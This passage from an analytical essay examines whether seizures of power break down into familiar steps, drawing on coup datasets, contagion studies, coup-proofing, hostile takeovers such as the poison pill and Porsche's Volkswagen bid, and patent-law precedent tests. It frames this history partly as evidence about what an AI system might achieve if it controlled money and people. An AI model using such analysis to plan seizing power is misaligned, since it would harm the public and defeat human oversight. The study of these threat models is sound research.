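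The final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was similar in most regions, from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia. In Europe it was 33 per cent, but Europe had only 12 attempts. Plotters succeeded more often towards the end of the period, with 12 successes in 18 attempts from 2003 onwards.

*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses an updated version of the list, reports 491 attempts since 1950 and still finds that about half succeeded. The data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), and there was an attempt in about 4 per cent of them. On 29 August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger to the list and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

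The University of Illinois maintains a much longer list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. It covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. Of the attempts, 54 per cent succeeded, or 41 per cent if we count the conspiracies as failures.

The two counts differ partly because the Cline Center's starts five years earlier and includes plots. Powell and Thyne leave plots out because large news organisations often miss them and governments have an incentive to invent them as a pretext for arresting people. The Cline Center also includes some kinds of event that Powell and Thyne reject, such as self-coups. In one update it added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

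The Cline Center's count for 1945 to 2019 was 943 when Chansirik's *Documenting Coups D'état That Occurred After World War II* described it. Much of the growth since then has come from searching the past more thoroughly. Its researchers found another 47 by going through Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *Varieties of Coups D'état* to record who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime.

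The lists are least reliable for failed coups, because a scuffle at a barracks is easier to miss than a new president. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017), a data appendix that re-examines Powell and Thyne's cases, covers the successful coups in about three pages and the failed ones in well over a hundred. So the true success rate of overt attempts may be somewhat below half, and is unlikely to be far above it.

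### Why a list of successes misleads

Someone who learned about coups from history or the news would probably guess a much higher success rate. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin tried to remove President Patrice Talon and announced that they were in charge, but they failed. AFP then published a recap of ten successful African coups since 2020, which Modern Ghana ran as *Africa coups*. In those ten, the soldiers usually arrested the president and made the same announcement, so a reader of the recap could conclude that this is how to take over a country. Sudan also had a failed coup in 2021, a month before a successful one, and Vanguard's *Coup D'etat* (2025) mentions that the president of Guinea-Bissau had survived two attempts before the one that removed him.

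Selection on success means studying only the cases that worked, which can be badly misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 coup attempts succeed. In some attempts the plotters seize the national broadcaster, and in some they have the support of the army's top commander.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized the broadcaster | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Did not seize it | 10 | 10 | 50% |
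| Had the commander's support | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Did not have it | 20 | 40 | 33% |

In this invented example, plotters with the commander's support were more than twice as likely to win as those without it, while plotters who seized the broadcaster did no better than those who didn't. A historian can discover this only by looking at the failures. If she studies only the 50 successes, she will find that 80 per cent of them seized the broadcaster and 60 per cent had the commander's support, and she will rank the broadcaster first. The gap in success rates between plotters with and without the commander's support is close to the real one that Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz found between officers from the political elite and other officers.

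The same problem affects any account of how Cortés or Clive succeeded. Their steps may have mattered a great deal, but they could have taken those steps and won even if the steps made no difference.

Even a complete list of attempts covers only the plotters who chose to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, sometimes along with their families, so they go ahead only when they have some assurance of success. If 1,000 groups of discontented officers consider a coup and the 100 with the best prospects try, a success rate of 50 per cent applies only to those 100, and the other 900 would presumably have done worse. This selection also complicates the comparison in the table, because officers who went ahead without the commander may have had some other advantage, such as a president who was abroad. If so, the table understates how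 much the commander's support matters.

Coup plotters also start with large advantages, since they are already inside the state and most of them command soldiers. An actor with neither advantage would be unwise to expect even odds from the same steps.

### Do coups spread from country to country?

The data can also help show whether plotters copy one another. Sub-Saharan Africa had five coups in the first two months of 1966, so some of the plotters may have got the idea from others.

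Li and Thompson (1975) ran the first worldwide test of whether coups spread, in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*. They used counts of successful and unsuccessful military coups from 1946 to 1970, for the world and for selected regions. If coups happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of exactly *k* coups in a year is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!, the Poisson distribution. Li and Thompson compared this with a "contagious" version, in which one coup makes another more likely, so that coups bunch together in some years. They also tested whether a year with many coups tended to be followed by another. They concluded that earlier coups affected the probability of coups elsewhere, and speculated that news of a coup encouraged officers in other countries.

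However, bunching can have causes other than contagion. Suppose a region averages two coups a year during a quiet decade and six a year during a turbulent one, and no coup influences another. The average over both decades is four a year. If the rate had been constant, the variance (a measure of how much the yearly counts spread out) would also have been four. But each decade's rate differs from the average by two, which adds 2² = 4, so the variance is eight. The extra variance makes the coups look contagious, even though it comes entirely from the change in rate between decades.

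Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that Li and Thompson could not rule this out. Geography causes a similar problem. If coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup is ten times as likely to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if the plotters have never heard of each other. Miller, Joseph and Ohl therefore accounted for each region's tendency to have coups and for changes over time.

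They still had to make many debatable choices, such as how long a coup's influence might last and which other causes to allow for, so they ran every combination, a method called extreme bounds analysis. They also tried several ideas of which countries might influence each other, including neighbours and trading partners. Virtually none of the nearly 1.2 million estimates showed a meaningful effect. When they applied the same method to seven other kinds of political event, they found strong evidence that protests and other relatively peaceful mass movements spread. They found some evidence that civil wars and revolutions spread, but only between neighbours.

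I find this persuasive as an answer to Li and Thompson, but it doesn't show that plotters learn nothing from precedents. The test measures whether a coup in one country makes a coup in another more likely. Plotters who had already decided to act could copy every detail of a coup from thirty years before, as Turkey's plotters did to some extent in 2016, without affecting the test's result. A coup next door might also encourage officers and alarm their president, who then takes precautions, so that the two effects roughly cancel.

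Miller and colleagues' explanation fits the historical reply rather well. Ordinary citizens planning a mass protest have often never done it before, so they need examples. Officers usually already know how to carry out a coup, and they look for guidance mainly in their own country's past. If that is right, the steps are so familiar that another foreign example adds very little.

### The African coups since 2020

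Miller and his co-authors published before the recent wave of coups began, so their result does not cover it. According to TRT World's *1950 to 2023*, Africa had around four coups a year between 1960 and 2000, and about two a year from 2000 to 2019. Soldiers then took power in Mali in August 2020 and again in May 2021, in Guinea and Sudan later in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon within five weeks of each other in 2023. They also took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau in November.

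Benin's plotters failed that December. Niger's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, then faced an attempt on 29 August 2026. Shooting began in the capital, Niamey, at about 1 a.m., according to allAfrica's *Afrique*. The mutineers tried to take the presidential palace, the airport and the national television station, which went off the air for a little over an hour. They also held fellow soldiers captive at an air base. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) quotes state media as referring to "hundreds of disaffected soldiers". Tchiani's forces retook the base by early evening with Russian help.

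Any reader of Luttwak would recognise those targets, and the speeches are familiar too. Seydou Ouattara writes in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) that the successful plotters since 2020 all "followed the same script", in which corruption has hollowed out the state and the army must restore what politicians destroyed. Modern Ghana's *The Paradox Of Power* notes that in Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew Paul-Henri Damiba in September 2022 for failing to defeat the jihadists. Damiba had given the same reason for overthrowing the elected president eight months earlier.

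A shared script is evidence of copying, but not proof. The armies of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were all losing soldiers to jihadist insurgencies, so their officers would have had much the same complaint even if they had never heard each other's broadcasts.

In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou attributes the 2026 attempt to the rulers' own failures, which he argues are producing new plotters whether or not anyone is imitating a neighbour. Tchiani justified his 2023 coup by citing the government's failure against the insurgents, but the violence got worse under him and reached the capital. Junior officers do most of the fighting and have little say in how the generals run the war. In 2025 soldiers at a desert garrison mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.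 Ben Hammou sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso.

Shared insurgencies do not explain the coups in Gabon or Madagascar well. In Gabon, officers acted less than an hour after the president was declared the winner of a disputed election, and in Madagascar, weeks of street protests came first. Officers in these countries may have learned from earlier coups how other governments react, rather than a new step in seizing power. Mali's neighbours, for example, imposed sanctions after its coup, then lifted some of them when the junta produced a two-year plan for a return to elections. An officer elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the punishment for a successful coup was bearable. Coups that spread this way would be a kind of contagion, and researchers could test for it.

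### How rulers make coups fail

Rulers have studied coups as well. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan examined how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves. Iraq and Syria both had frequent coups until around 1970 and no successful ones afterwards.

Quinlivan found that these rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own ethnic or religious group. They built a second armed force outside the regular army and set up several security agencies that watched everyone, including one another. They also encouraged professional expertise in the regular army and spent enough money to make the arrangement worth supporting.

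The second force only has to be near the palace and the radio station and strong enough to turn a quick seizure into a fight, even if it couldn't defeat the army. In Singh's theory, such a force helps because a guard recruited from the ruler's own clan expects to lose everything if he falls, so it has much less reason than most to join whichever side seems to be winning. Other officers know this, so they are less likely to believe a broadcast announcing that the coup has already succeeded.

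Quinlivan's cases have the same weakness as a list of successful coups, since he studied rulers who had survived. Erica De Bruin tested the idea more broadly in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), using data on many countries' security forces from 1960 to 2010. She found that coup attempts were more likely to fail where the ruler had presidential guards, militarised police or militias to balance the army. But creating such a force seemed to make an attempt more likely in the following year, probably because army officers saw it as a threat to their position. The officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 resented the money and equipment he had given his guard regiment.

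A force that can stop a coup is also well placed to carry one out, as Niger's presidential guard has shown. The guard did most to defeat the 2026 attempt, along with Russia's Africa Corps, whose headquarters were on the air base that the mutineers attacked. Three years earlier the same guard, then commanded by Tchiani, had overthrown the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum.

The same step, such as taking the palace or the television station, can have very different odds of success depending on who is guarding the building and what they stand to lose.

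### Plots that leave no record

The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies are only those that someone discovered and reported, and a few may be inventions. Nobody knows how many other groups of officers talked about a coup and then dropped the idea. These missing cases matter for premise 3, the claim that an unfamiliar plan requires counterfactual simulation. A colonel who imagines the whole operation, sees that the air force will stay loyal and decides to do nothing has done this simulation, but he won't appear in any dataset. If most officers who can foresee failure don't act, the recorded failures will come disproportionately from people who misjudged their chances.

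We can't use the failure rate to measure how much foresight a coup needs. A failed attempt may have been a careless imitation of an old one, or a careful plan that went wrong because one brigade commander changed his mind, and both appear in the data simply as failures. We can learn more from interviews like Singh's, but his subjects were remembering events from decades earlier and had reasons to make their choices sound sensible.

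## Hostile corporate takeovers: when a step is used for the first time

A hostile takeover is an attempt to gain control of a company against the wishes of its board. The stakes are lower than when the East India Company took over Bengal, but the records are much better. Someone bidding for a large American company has to publish the price, the source of the money and the number of shares they already hold. The losing side often sues, and then a judge writes an account of who did what. Historians can't date the first time a soldier seized a ruler while pretending to be his friend, but these records let them date the first use of a takeover step, sometimes to the day, and read the document that introduced it.

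### The moves a bidder can make

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, and the board appoints the managers. A bidder usually starts by quietly buying a few per cent of the shares. This early stake often makes money even if the bid fails, because the share price rises when other investors learn that somebody wants to buy the company. Financial History (2026) describes how Charles Bluhdorn, who built the conglomerate Gulf & Western, attempted a hostile takeover of Muskegon Piston Ring. When he gave up and decided to sell, shares that had cost him $17 on average were worth $32. Failed coup plotters often go to prison, so we should expect bidders to accept worse odds than plotters would.

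The bidder can then make a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from their owners, for example at $60 each, if enough owners accept by a deadline. It can also start a proxy fight, asking shareholders to replace the directors with its own candidates. The tenant who collected proxy votes to remove her chairman did this on a very small scale. A bidder can also borrow most of the price and repay the loan from the target's earnings and assets, which lets a small company buy a large one.

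In the early 1980s many bidders used a two-tier offer. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and a bidder offers $60 a share for the first 51 per cent and says the rest will later get $35. If all the shareholders accept, each sells about half of their shares at the high price and the rest at the low one, for an average of $47.75, which is less than the shares were worth before the offer. But anyone who refuses while the others accept gets only $35, so they all have a reason to sell. They are in much the same position as Singh's officers, who join a coup they dislike because they expect their colleagues to join.

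Most of these moves are old. *Origins of the Market* describes how William Durant won control of General Motors in 1915, without its board's consent, by buying shares on the market and offering other shareholders Chevrolet stock in exchange for theirs. Congress regulated tender offers in the Williams Act of 1968. According to the SEC Historical Society, the Act slowed takeovers for a while but also helped make them legitimate.

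### Inco makes hostile bids respectable

In July 1974 the International Nickel Company of Canada, or Inco, offered $28 a share for ESB, a battery maker in Philadelphia whose shares had been trading at about $20. ESB's managers objected and found a friendlier buyer, United Aircraft. Inco outbid it and won at $41.

Raiders and conglomerates had made hostile offers like this one for years, but Inco was the world's leading nickel producer, and its adviser, Morgan Stanley, was the most prestigious investment bank on Wall Street. Such banks had generally refused to work on hostile bids. After Morgan Stanley agreed to work on one, its competitors had little reason to keep refusing. In its 1974 annual report, quoted in Republic of Mining's *Inco Case Study* (2009), Inco proudly presented ESB as its first move into a completely new line of business. It got rid of ESB in the early 1980s at a heavy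 loss.

Before 1974, large companies knew how to make hostile bids but thought it beneath them. A list of steps would miss the change in attitude that year, because it would include the tender offer both before and after. A repertoire in Tilly's sense therefore depends on what people are willing to do as well as what they know how to do.

By 1981, a company new to hostile bids could also hire people who had worked on them before. When the chemical company DuPont joined a bidding war for the oil company Conoco that year, it hired Joseph Flom of the law firm Skadden Arps, and Morgan Stanley, where Robert Greenhill ran the takeover unit. Flom and Greenhill had both worked on Inco's bid. Conoco hired Martin Lipton of Wachtell Lipton. Institutional Investor's *DuPont and the New M&A* says that Lipton and Flom had "all but invented modern takeovers". DuPont's managers didn't need to know how to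 join the steps together, because they could pay someone who did.

Bidders' lack of money was the next constraint to weaken. Junk bonds pay high interest to compensate for a high risk of default. In the mid-1980s the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert began selling them to finance hostile bids by people with little money of their own. Risky bonds and borrowing against a target's assets were both old, but combining them with a tender offer put very large companies within reach of small bidders. Lipton had warned his clients that size alone no longer protected a company. The SEC Historical Society reports that the value of corporate acquisitions rose from $43 billion in 1979 to $246 billion in 1988.

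### The poison pill

The best-documented new step of the period was a defence, the poison pill. Lipton devised an early version in 1982 while representing the energy company El Paso, and replaced it in 1984 with the one that became known by that name. Under it, a board gives its shareholders the right to buy extra shares cheaply if somebody acquires more than a set percentage of the company without the board's approval, and the acquirer doesn't get that right.

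Anderson (2026), in *The Evolution of the Poison Pill*, works through an example with 100 million shares at $50 and a threshold of 20 per cent. Once a bidder crosses the threshold, the other shareholders can buy four new shares at half price, $100 in total, for each share they own. If the owners of the other 80 million shares all do so, they pay the company $8 billion for 320 million new shares.

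| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 420 million |
| Bidder's shares | 20 million | 20 million |
| Bidder's stake | 20% | 4.8% |
| Value of the company | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Value of one share | $50 | $30.95 |
| Value of the bidder's stake | $1 billion | $619 million |

The bidder loses $381 million, and the other shareholders gain the same amount between them. The board can cancel the rights for almost nothing before anyone crosses the threshold, so a bidder has to persuade the directors or replace them.

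Lipton's 1984 pill was much weaker than this. It had only a "flip-over" provision, which let the target's shareholders buy the bidder's own shares at a discount if the bidder went on to merge with the target. Critics pointed out that a bidder could take control without merging. In May 1985 Sir James Goldsmith did that to Crown Zellerbach, a paper company that had been the first to adopt the pill. The pill did him no harm, but because he had deliberately crossed its threshold, the directors could no longer cancel it, which made it harder for them to bring in a friendlier buyer.

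Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide which defences those companies can use. In June 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court let the oil company Unocal buy back shares from everyone except the raider T. Boone Pickens. The judges said that directors could resist a bid if they had reasonable grounds to see a threat and responded in proportion to it. In November the court upheld the pill in *Moran v. Household International*. Anderson thinks the pill's weakness helped it survive in court, since Goldsmith had just shown that a determined bidder could get past it.

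The stronger pill appeared in December. Skadden, which had attacked Lipton's pill in the *Household* case, wrote it with another law firm, Davis Polk, for the shipping company Sea-Land. Its "flip-in" provision, the mechanism in the table, took effect as soon as a bidder crossed the threshold. Anderson calls this "more audacity than innovation", because Lipton had put a narrower flip-in into a pill for Johnson Controls a year earlier. Boards later lowered the usual threshold from 20 per cent to 15 and then 10, according to a Delaware court opinion.

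### Was the pill a new step?

Anderson compared the texts of 3,500 pills, using methods that epidemiologists developed to trace outbreaks. He found that the first pill was 73 per cent identical to a warrant agreement, a standard contract that gives investors the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The draft agreement he used for this comparison dates from 1985, after the first pill, but his family tree also has a warrant agreement from 1983 at its root. The first pill shared only about 10 per cent of its text with Lipton's own 1982 version. Most later pills differ from their closest ancestor by less than 10 per cent.

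A sceptic could reasonably reply that shared wording is a poor measure of novelty, because the new clauses, though short, caused all the harm and changed who won takeover fights. Of the steps discussed so far, the flip-in pill comes closest to the decisive new step that would support premise 1. Even so, several firms took more than three years to develop it, and each version made a small change to something lawyers already used.

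Anderson argues that the court's approval mattered more than the drafting. Other firms could read the pill's text in 1984, but only two companies that Wachtell did not advise adopted one that year. After the ruling, even Skadden sent its clients a binder of several hundred pages with its own version. According to the law professor Jeffrey Gordon, the approval did not extend to a later use of the pill. Dozens of boards adopted pills during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the Delaware courts rejected the argument that a pill could protect managers from disruption by activist shareholders.

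Lipton's main act of foresight was to leave a flip-in out of the pill. The Lipton Archive's *The 1980s Takeover Era and Lipton's Stockholder Rights Plan* says that he doubted whether a flip-in was valid, and that omitting it helped when the pill reached the Delaware Supreme Court. Anderson treats the omission as an apparent strategy. On either account, Lipton was predicting how judges would react to a document they had not yet seen, which is a modest example of the counterfactual simulation in premise 3, though he was less successful at predicting what Goldsmith would do.

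Bidders responded to the pill by combining two old moves, a tender offer and a proxy fight to elect directors who would cancel the rights. Many boards were staggered, with only a third of the directors up for election each year, so winning a majority could take two annual meetings. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied hostile bids between 1996 and 2000. The first bidder succeeded 34 per cent of the time against targets without an effective staggered board and 14 per cent of the time against targets with one. Both rates are lower than the roughly even odds in the coup records, even though the bidders had some of the best advisers in the world.

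Counts of failed bids can mislead too. Lipton argued that shareholders did well when their companies fought off a bidder, citing the investment bank Kidder Peabody's figures on offers defeated between 1973 and 1982. After the bid, shares in 81 per cent of the targets had traded above the offer price. But the list in the Lipton Archive's *Takeovers* (1983) leaves out companies that were later bought. It also compares the offer with the highest price the shares had reached since, so a share that rose above the offer for one week and then collapsed would count as a success.

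### How the pill spread

In *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997), the sociologists Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve compared how the pill and the golden parachute spread among large American industrial companies. A golden parachute is a contract that pays senior managers a large sum if they lose their jobs after a takeover. Davis and Greve recorded when each company adopted either device during the decade, and estimated how much more likely a company was to adopt one after companies connected to it had done so. Two companies could be connected by a shared director or by having their headquarters in the same area.

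Poison pills spread quickly, mainly through shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly, mainly among companies in the same area. Davis and Greve explain the difference partly by what directors considered legitimate. A director could recommend a pill to another board as a way to protect shareholders, but a parachute looked more like a favour to the managers, and companies were guided by what their neighbours found acceptable.

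This looks like real contagion, which Miller and colleagues could not find for coups. But companies that share a director may also share a law firm, and Anderson's texts split into two large families, one from Wachtell and one from Skadden. Lawyers may therefore account for some of the spread that the study attributes to directors. Shared directors also seem to have lost this influence, since Chu and Davis (2016) report that connections to earlier adopters no longer explain how practices spread between boards.

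### Porsche and Volkswagen

Porsche's attempt to take over Volkswagen in 2008 is a harder case, because it surprised investors who had bet enormous sums on their estimates of what Volkswagen's shares were worth.

Porsche was much smaller than Volkswagen but had been buying its shares since 2005. In September 2008 it disclosed a stake of 35.14 per cent. Many hedge funds thought Volkswagen's share price was too high, so they sold the shares short. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Even if the price rises, the short seller has to buy shares to return to the lender.

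On Sunday 26 October Porsche announced that it owned 42.6 per cent of VW's ordinary shares and had cash-settled options on another 31.5 per cent. If the share price rises, an option of this kind pays its holder in money instead of shares. If Porsche had an option at €100 and the price went to €200, the bank that sold the option would owe Porsche €100. Banks usually protect themselves by buying the shares, so those shares leave the market although Porsche doesn't own them. *Porsche makes a further €6.84bn on VW options* explains that German rules did not require Porsche to disclose such options.

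The German state of Lower Saxony held just over 20 per cent of Volkswagen, which left about 6 per cent for anyone else to buy. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Hedge Fund Holders of Short Positions in Volkswagen Sue Porsche*, the funds that later sued had sold short more than 13 per cent. They needed more than twice as many shares as were for sale. The price rose from €210.52 on Friday to €1,005.01 on Tuesday and fell to €512 on Wednesday (*Porsche makes €6.83bn on VW options*). Volkswagen was briefly the most valuable listed company in the world.

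Every part of this had been done before. Buying up a stock so that short sellers cannot escape is called a corner, and the investor behind Bronte Capital (2008) immediately compared Porsche's position to the 1920 corner in the American carmaker Stutz. *Porsche, Volkswagen, and CSX* pairs the case with that of two funds, TCI and 3G, which had used derivatives to build a position in the American railway CSX without prior disclosure. An even closer precedent came from Germany, where the family firm Schaeffler revealed in July 2008 that it had used cash-settled contracts to prepare a bid for the much larger tyre maker Continental. The German regulator decided in August that Schaeffler had not broken the disclosure rules.

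Whether Porsche's move was new depends on how we describe it. Cornering a stock was at least a century old, but nobody had used undisclosed options to tie up nearly a third of a company while a government held another fifth. Both descriptions are accurate, and the same problem of choosing a description arises whenever we break an event into steps. To avoid their losses, the hedge funds needed to know the size of Porsche's hidden options position. They already understood options and short squeezes, and the calculation only required adding up the stakes. They could have learned from a library of precedents only that such a hidden position might exist.

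The purpose of the announcement is still in dispute. Allen, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage*, argue that it was a manipulation designed to save Porsche from insolvency. Porsche said it wanted to give short sellers a chance to close their positions calmly. In 2016, a Stuttgart court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive and finance director of market manipulation. The options had already earned Porsche €6.83 billion in the business year that ended in July 2008, so it could have had good reasons to buy them without foreseeing the squeeze.

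Porsche managed the financial steps brilliantly, but it misjudged what politicians would do, and the takeover failed. It wanted 75 per cent of Volkswagen to control the company's cash, but a special German law let Lower Saxony block this with its 20 per cent. Porsche had counted on European law to get rid of that rule, but the German parliament kept it. Porsche had also borrowed heavily, and credit was drying up. In 2009 it agreed to let Volkswagen take over its car business instead.

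### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

By the 2020s bidders had a standard sequence to follow. In December 2025 Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN, agreed to sell its studio and streaming business to Netflix. Three days later David Ellison's Paramount made a tender offer of $30 a share to Warner's shareholders, complaining that Warner's managers had never properly engaged with its offers. In January Paramount sued in Delaware for more information about the Netflix deal and said it would nominate its own directors. Warner's board kept recommending Netflix. Arab News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026) reports that Netflix withdrew after Paramount raised its offer to $31, and that Paramount and Warner signed an agreement in late February.

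Twelve states sued to stop the merger in July 2026. Paramount settled by promising, among other things, to release at least 30 films a year in cinemas, and a federal judge approved the settlement on 30 September. The deal closed on 6 October. According to Outlook India's *Hollywood Just Got A New Giant*, the Ellison family, sovereign wealth funds and other investors put in $47 billion of new equity. Gulf News' *Hollywood reshaped* puts the combined company's debt at about $80 billion.

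Nearly all of this would have been familiar to a lawyer in 1989. That year an earlier Paramount made a hostile cash offer for Time, the magazine publisher, which had agreed to merge with Warner Communications. Paramount lost because the Delaware courts let Time's board buy Warner instead. The sequence in 2025 was very similar, but this time the bidder won, seemingly mainly because Ellison kept raising the price. He made nine offers, according to DT Next's *Paramount Closes Deal for Warner Bros. Discovery, Creating Media Behemoth*, and Netflix decided not to match the last one.

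### How far takeovers resemble other seizures of power

A bidder needs much less than a conqueror or a plotter, because once it owns the company, the courts do most of the enforcing. Once Paramount owned Warner, it had the legal right to appoint the managers, and anyone who ignored them could lose their job. Keeping control may be the hardest part of a seizure without that legal backing. Cortés held Moctezuma captive for months and still lost the city.

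Bidders also pay for the shares they acquire. A two-tier offer puts unfair pressure on shareholders, and a judge may call it coercive, but it involves no threat of violence. We can therefore learn a lot from takeovers about how far an actor can get with money, contracts and hired experts, but almost nothing about force. Those means still account for a good deal of what an AI system might do if it could control money and people were willing to act for it.

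Both the target and the bidder normally survive a hostile bid. Ellison could make a ninth offer after eight had failed, whereas a colonel whose coup fails rarely gets to plan another. Being able to try again makes foresight less important, but bidders can do so only because everyone involved expects the courts to keep the contest peaceful.

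## What follows, and what does not, from familiar steps

Porsche's hidden stake in Volkswagen looks old or new depending on how we describe it, and so does every other step in the historical record. The historical reply is that a catastrophic plan may break down into steps that people have taken before, so it needs a way to decide which steps count as old. Even if the plan does break down that way, someone still has to choose the steps, put them in order and survive the ones that go wrong.

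### When an earlier case counts as a precedent

Any plan can look familiar or new, depending on how much detail we use to describe it. "Gain allies, raise money and remove the people in charge" covers both the conquest of Mexico and the tenant's campaign against her chairman. Described in more detail, the conquest looks new, since nobody before November 1519 had taken a Mexica ruler hostage in Tenochtitlan. A defender of the reply and a sceptic can therefore each always win by choosing the level of detail that suits them.

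A more useful rule is that a step has a precedent only if knowing the earlier case would help someone perform it, beyond giving them the bare idea. Hearing that other people have gained allies doesn't help anyone gain one. But a commander who hears how the Castilians profited from Boabdil's revolt against his father learns to look for a ruling family at war with itself and offer one side support.

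Patent law has to answer nearly the same question, because an inventor can't patent something that already exists. The manual that the USPTO, the American patent office, gives its examiners says that an earlier document can show an invention isn't new only if it has enough detail for a person of ordinary skill in the field to carry the invention out. *2121.01 Use of Prior Art in Rejections Where Operability is in Question*, a section of the same manual, adds that naming or describing a thing is not enough if making it would still take undue experimentation. Examiners do not need proof that the earlier invention was effective. That standard would be too lenient for seizures of power, because a step that has never worked may not be possible.

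Cortés's founding of Veracruz passes the test easily, because Balboa's rise at Darién gave a man in Cortés's position a method to follow, from choosing officials to sending gold to Spain.

The seizure of Moctezuma was only partly familiar. The earlier capture of Caonabo would help someone plan the arrest, but not govern through the prisoner afterwards, which is where Cortés had trouble. "Taking a ruler hostage" therefore includes both a familiar step and an unfamiliar one. Thirteen years later, Pizarro had a precedent for both.

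For Porsche, the answer depends on the date. The Stutz corner of 1920 would help an investor see how much trapped short sellers will pay, but not how to build an enormous stake without disclosing it. Schaeffler's cash-settled contracts would help with that, but they became public only in July 2008, after Porsche had bought options of its own. Porsche therefore can't have learned the technique from that case, though the case could have reassured it before its announcement in October.

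People can disagree about how to apply the rule, because an earlier case can help a little or a lot, depending on who uses it. A description of an appendix operation helps a surgeon far more than a plumber. The men who built the catapult at Tenochtitlan presumably knew roughly what one looked like. In principle, researchers could measure the help by giving two groups the same task and letting only one read about the earlier case, but historians can't run that experiment on Cortés's conquest.

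Still, the rule excludes the worst arguments on both sides. It stops defenders from citing "gaining allies" as a precedent for everything, and sceptics from calling bribery new merely because the money now moves by bank transfer. Older cases of bribery are still a guide to whom to approach and how much to offer.

### Choosing the steps and putting them in order

Even if every step in a plan passes this test, choosing and ordering the steps is a separate task that may be entirely unfamiliar. Patent law is again a useful comparison. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex, Inc.* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a patent claim on a car's accelerator pedal that combined an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor, both of which already existed. In the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, the judges wrote that showing each element was already known does not prove a combination obvious, and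 that it can be important to identify a reason for combining them. They still found this claim obvious, because carmakers were already replacing mechanical pedals with electronic ones, which gave an engineer a good reason to put the two parts together.

Without such a reason, the number of combinations is overwhelming. An agent that knows 20 moves and needs a chain of ten has 20 choices at each position, which makes 20<sup>10</sup>, or 10.24 trillion, possible chains. (If it can't repeat a move, there are still about 670 billion.) Checking all 10.24 trillion at a million a second would take about four months, and each check would mean predicting how other people would react.

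The difficulty of the search depends largely on whether the agent can tell if each step was right before taking the next. A thief opening a combination lock with ten dials and 20 positions on each may need 10.24 trillion tries if the lock gives no sign until every dial is correct. He needs at most 200 if each dial clicks at its correct position.

People seizing power can tell whether some of their steps have worked. When the ruler of Hyderabad gave the French the revenue of several districts, Bussy could see whether the money arrived. But a step can also seem to work without bringing them closer to power. De Soto got food and porters from the chiefs he took hostage, yet after three years he was no closer to a conquest.

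The historical record contains whole chains as well as single moves, which makes the search much smaller. Pizarro could start from what Cortés had done. Replacing one step in a known chain of ten with another of the 20 moves gives only 190 variants, and replacing two gives another 16,245.

This seems closer to how people usually work. In *Contentious Performances* (2008), Tilly recalls that he got the idea of a repertoire while studying popular protest in France from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. He noticed that ordinary people kept to the same few forms of protest and changed them only slowly. In the seventeenth century, they seized high-priced food and attacked tax collectors in much the same way year after year. He also noticed that villagers of that period never went on strike, picketed or stripped naked in protest, although they could have, and people in other times and places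 readily did.

Tilly's observation both supports and weakens the historical reply. If people take a script they already know and change it "bit by bit", then an agent may not need to search trillions of chains to do what they did. But a villager who could stand outside a gate and shout already had every part of a picket, and nobody combined them. An agent can likewise have all the pieces of a plan for a very long time without finding it.

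Tilly meant the repertoire as a hypothesis, and he was disappointed that other scholars adopted the word without testing it. He eventually tested it himself, mainly on British protests between 1758 and 1834, and admitted that he was not the ideal judge of his own idea. The people he studied were also mostly making demands on the powerful, which takes a much shorter chain of steps than seizing power.

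*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) counts combinations on a much larger scale, using US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new about each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000. The researchers treated each code as a part and each set of codes as a combination. They found that 77 per cent of patents had at least two codes. After about 1870 the stock of codes grew much more slowly than the number of patents, but new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate. About 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used.

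The inventors combined parts selectively. A list of 161,000 codes allows about 13 billion different pairs, and vastly more sets of three or four, so random choices would hardly ever produce the same set twice. Inventors also tended to combine closely related parts. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes are in one broad class of technology. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

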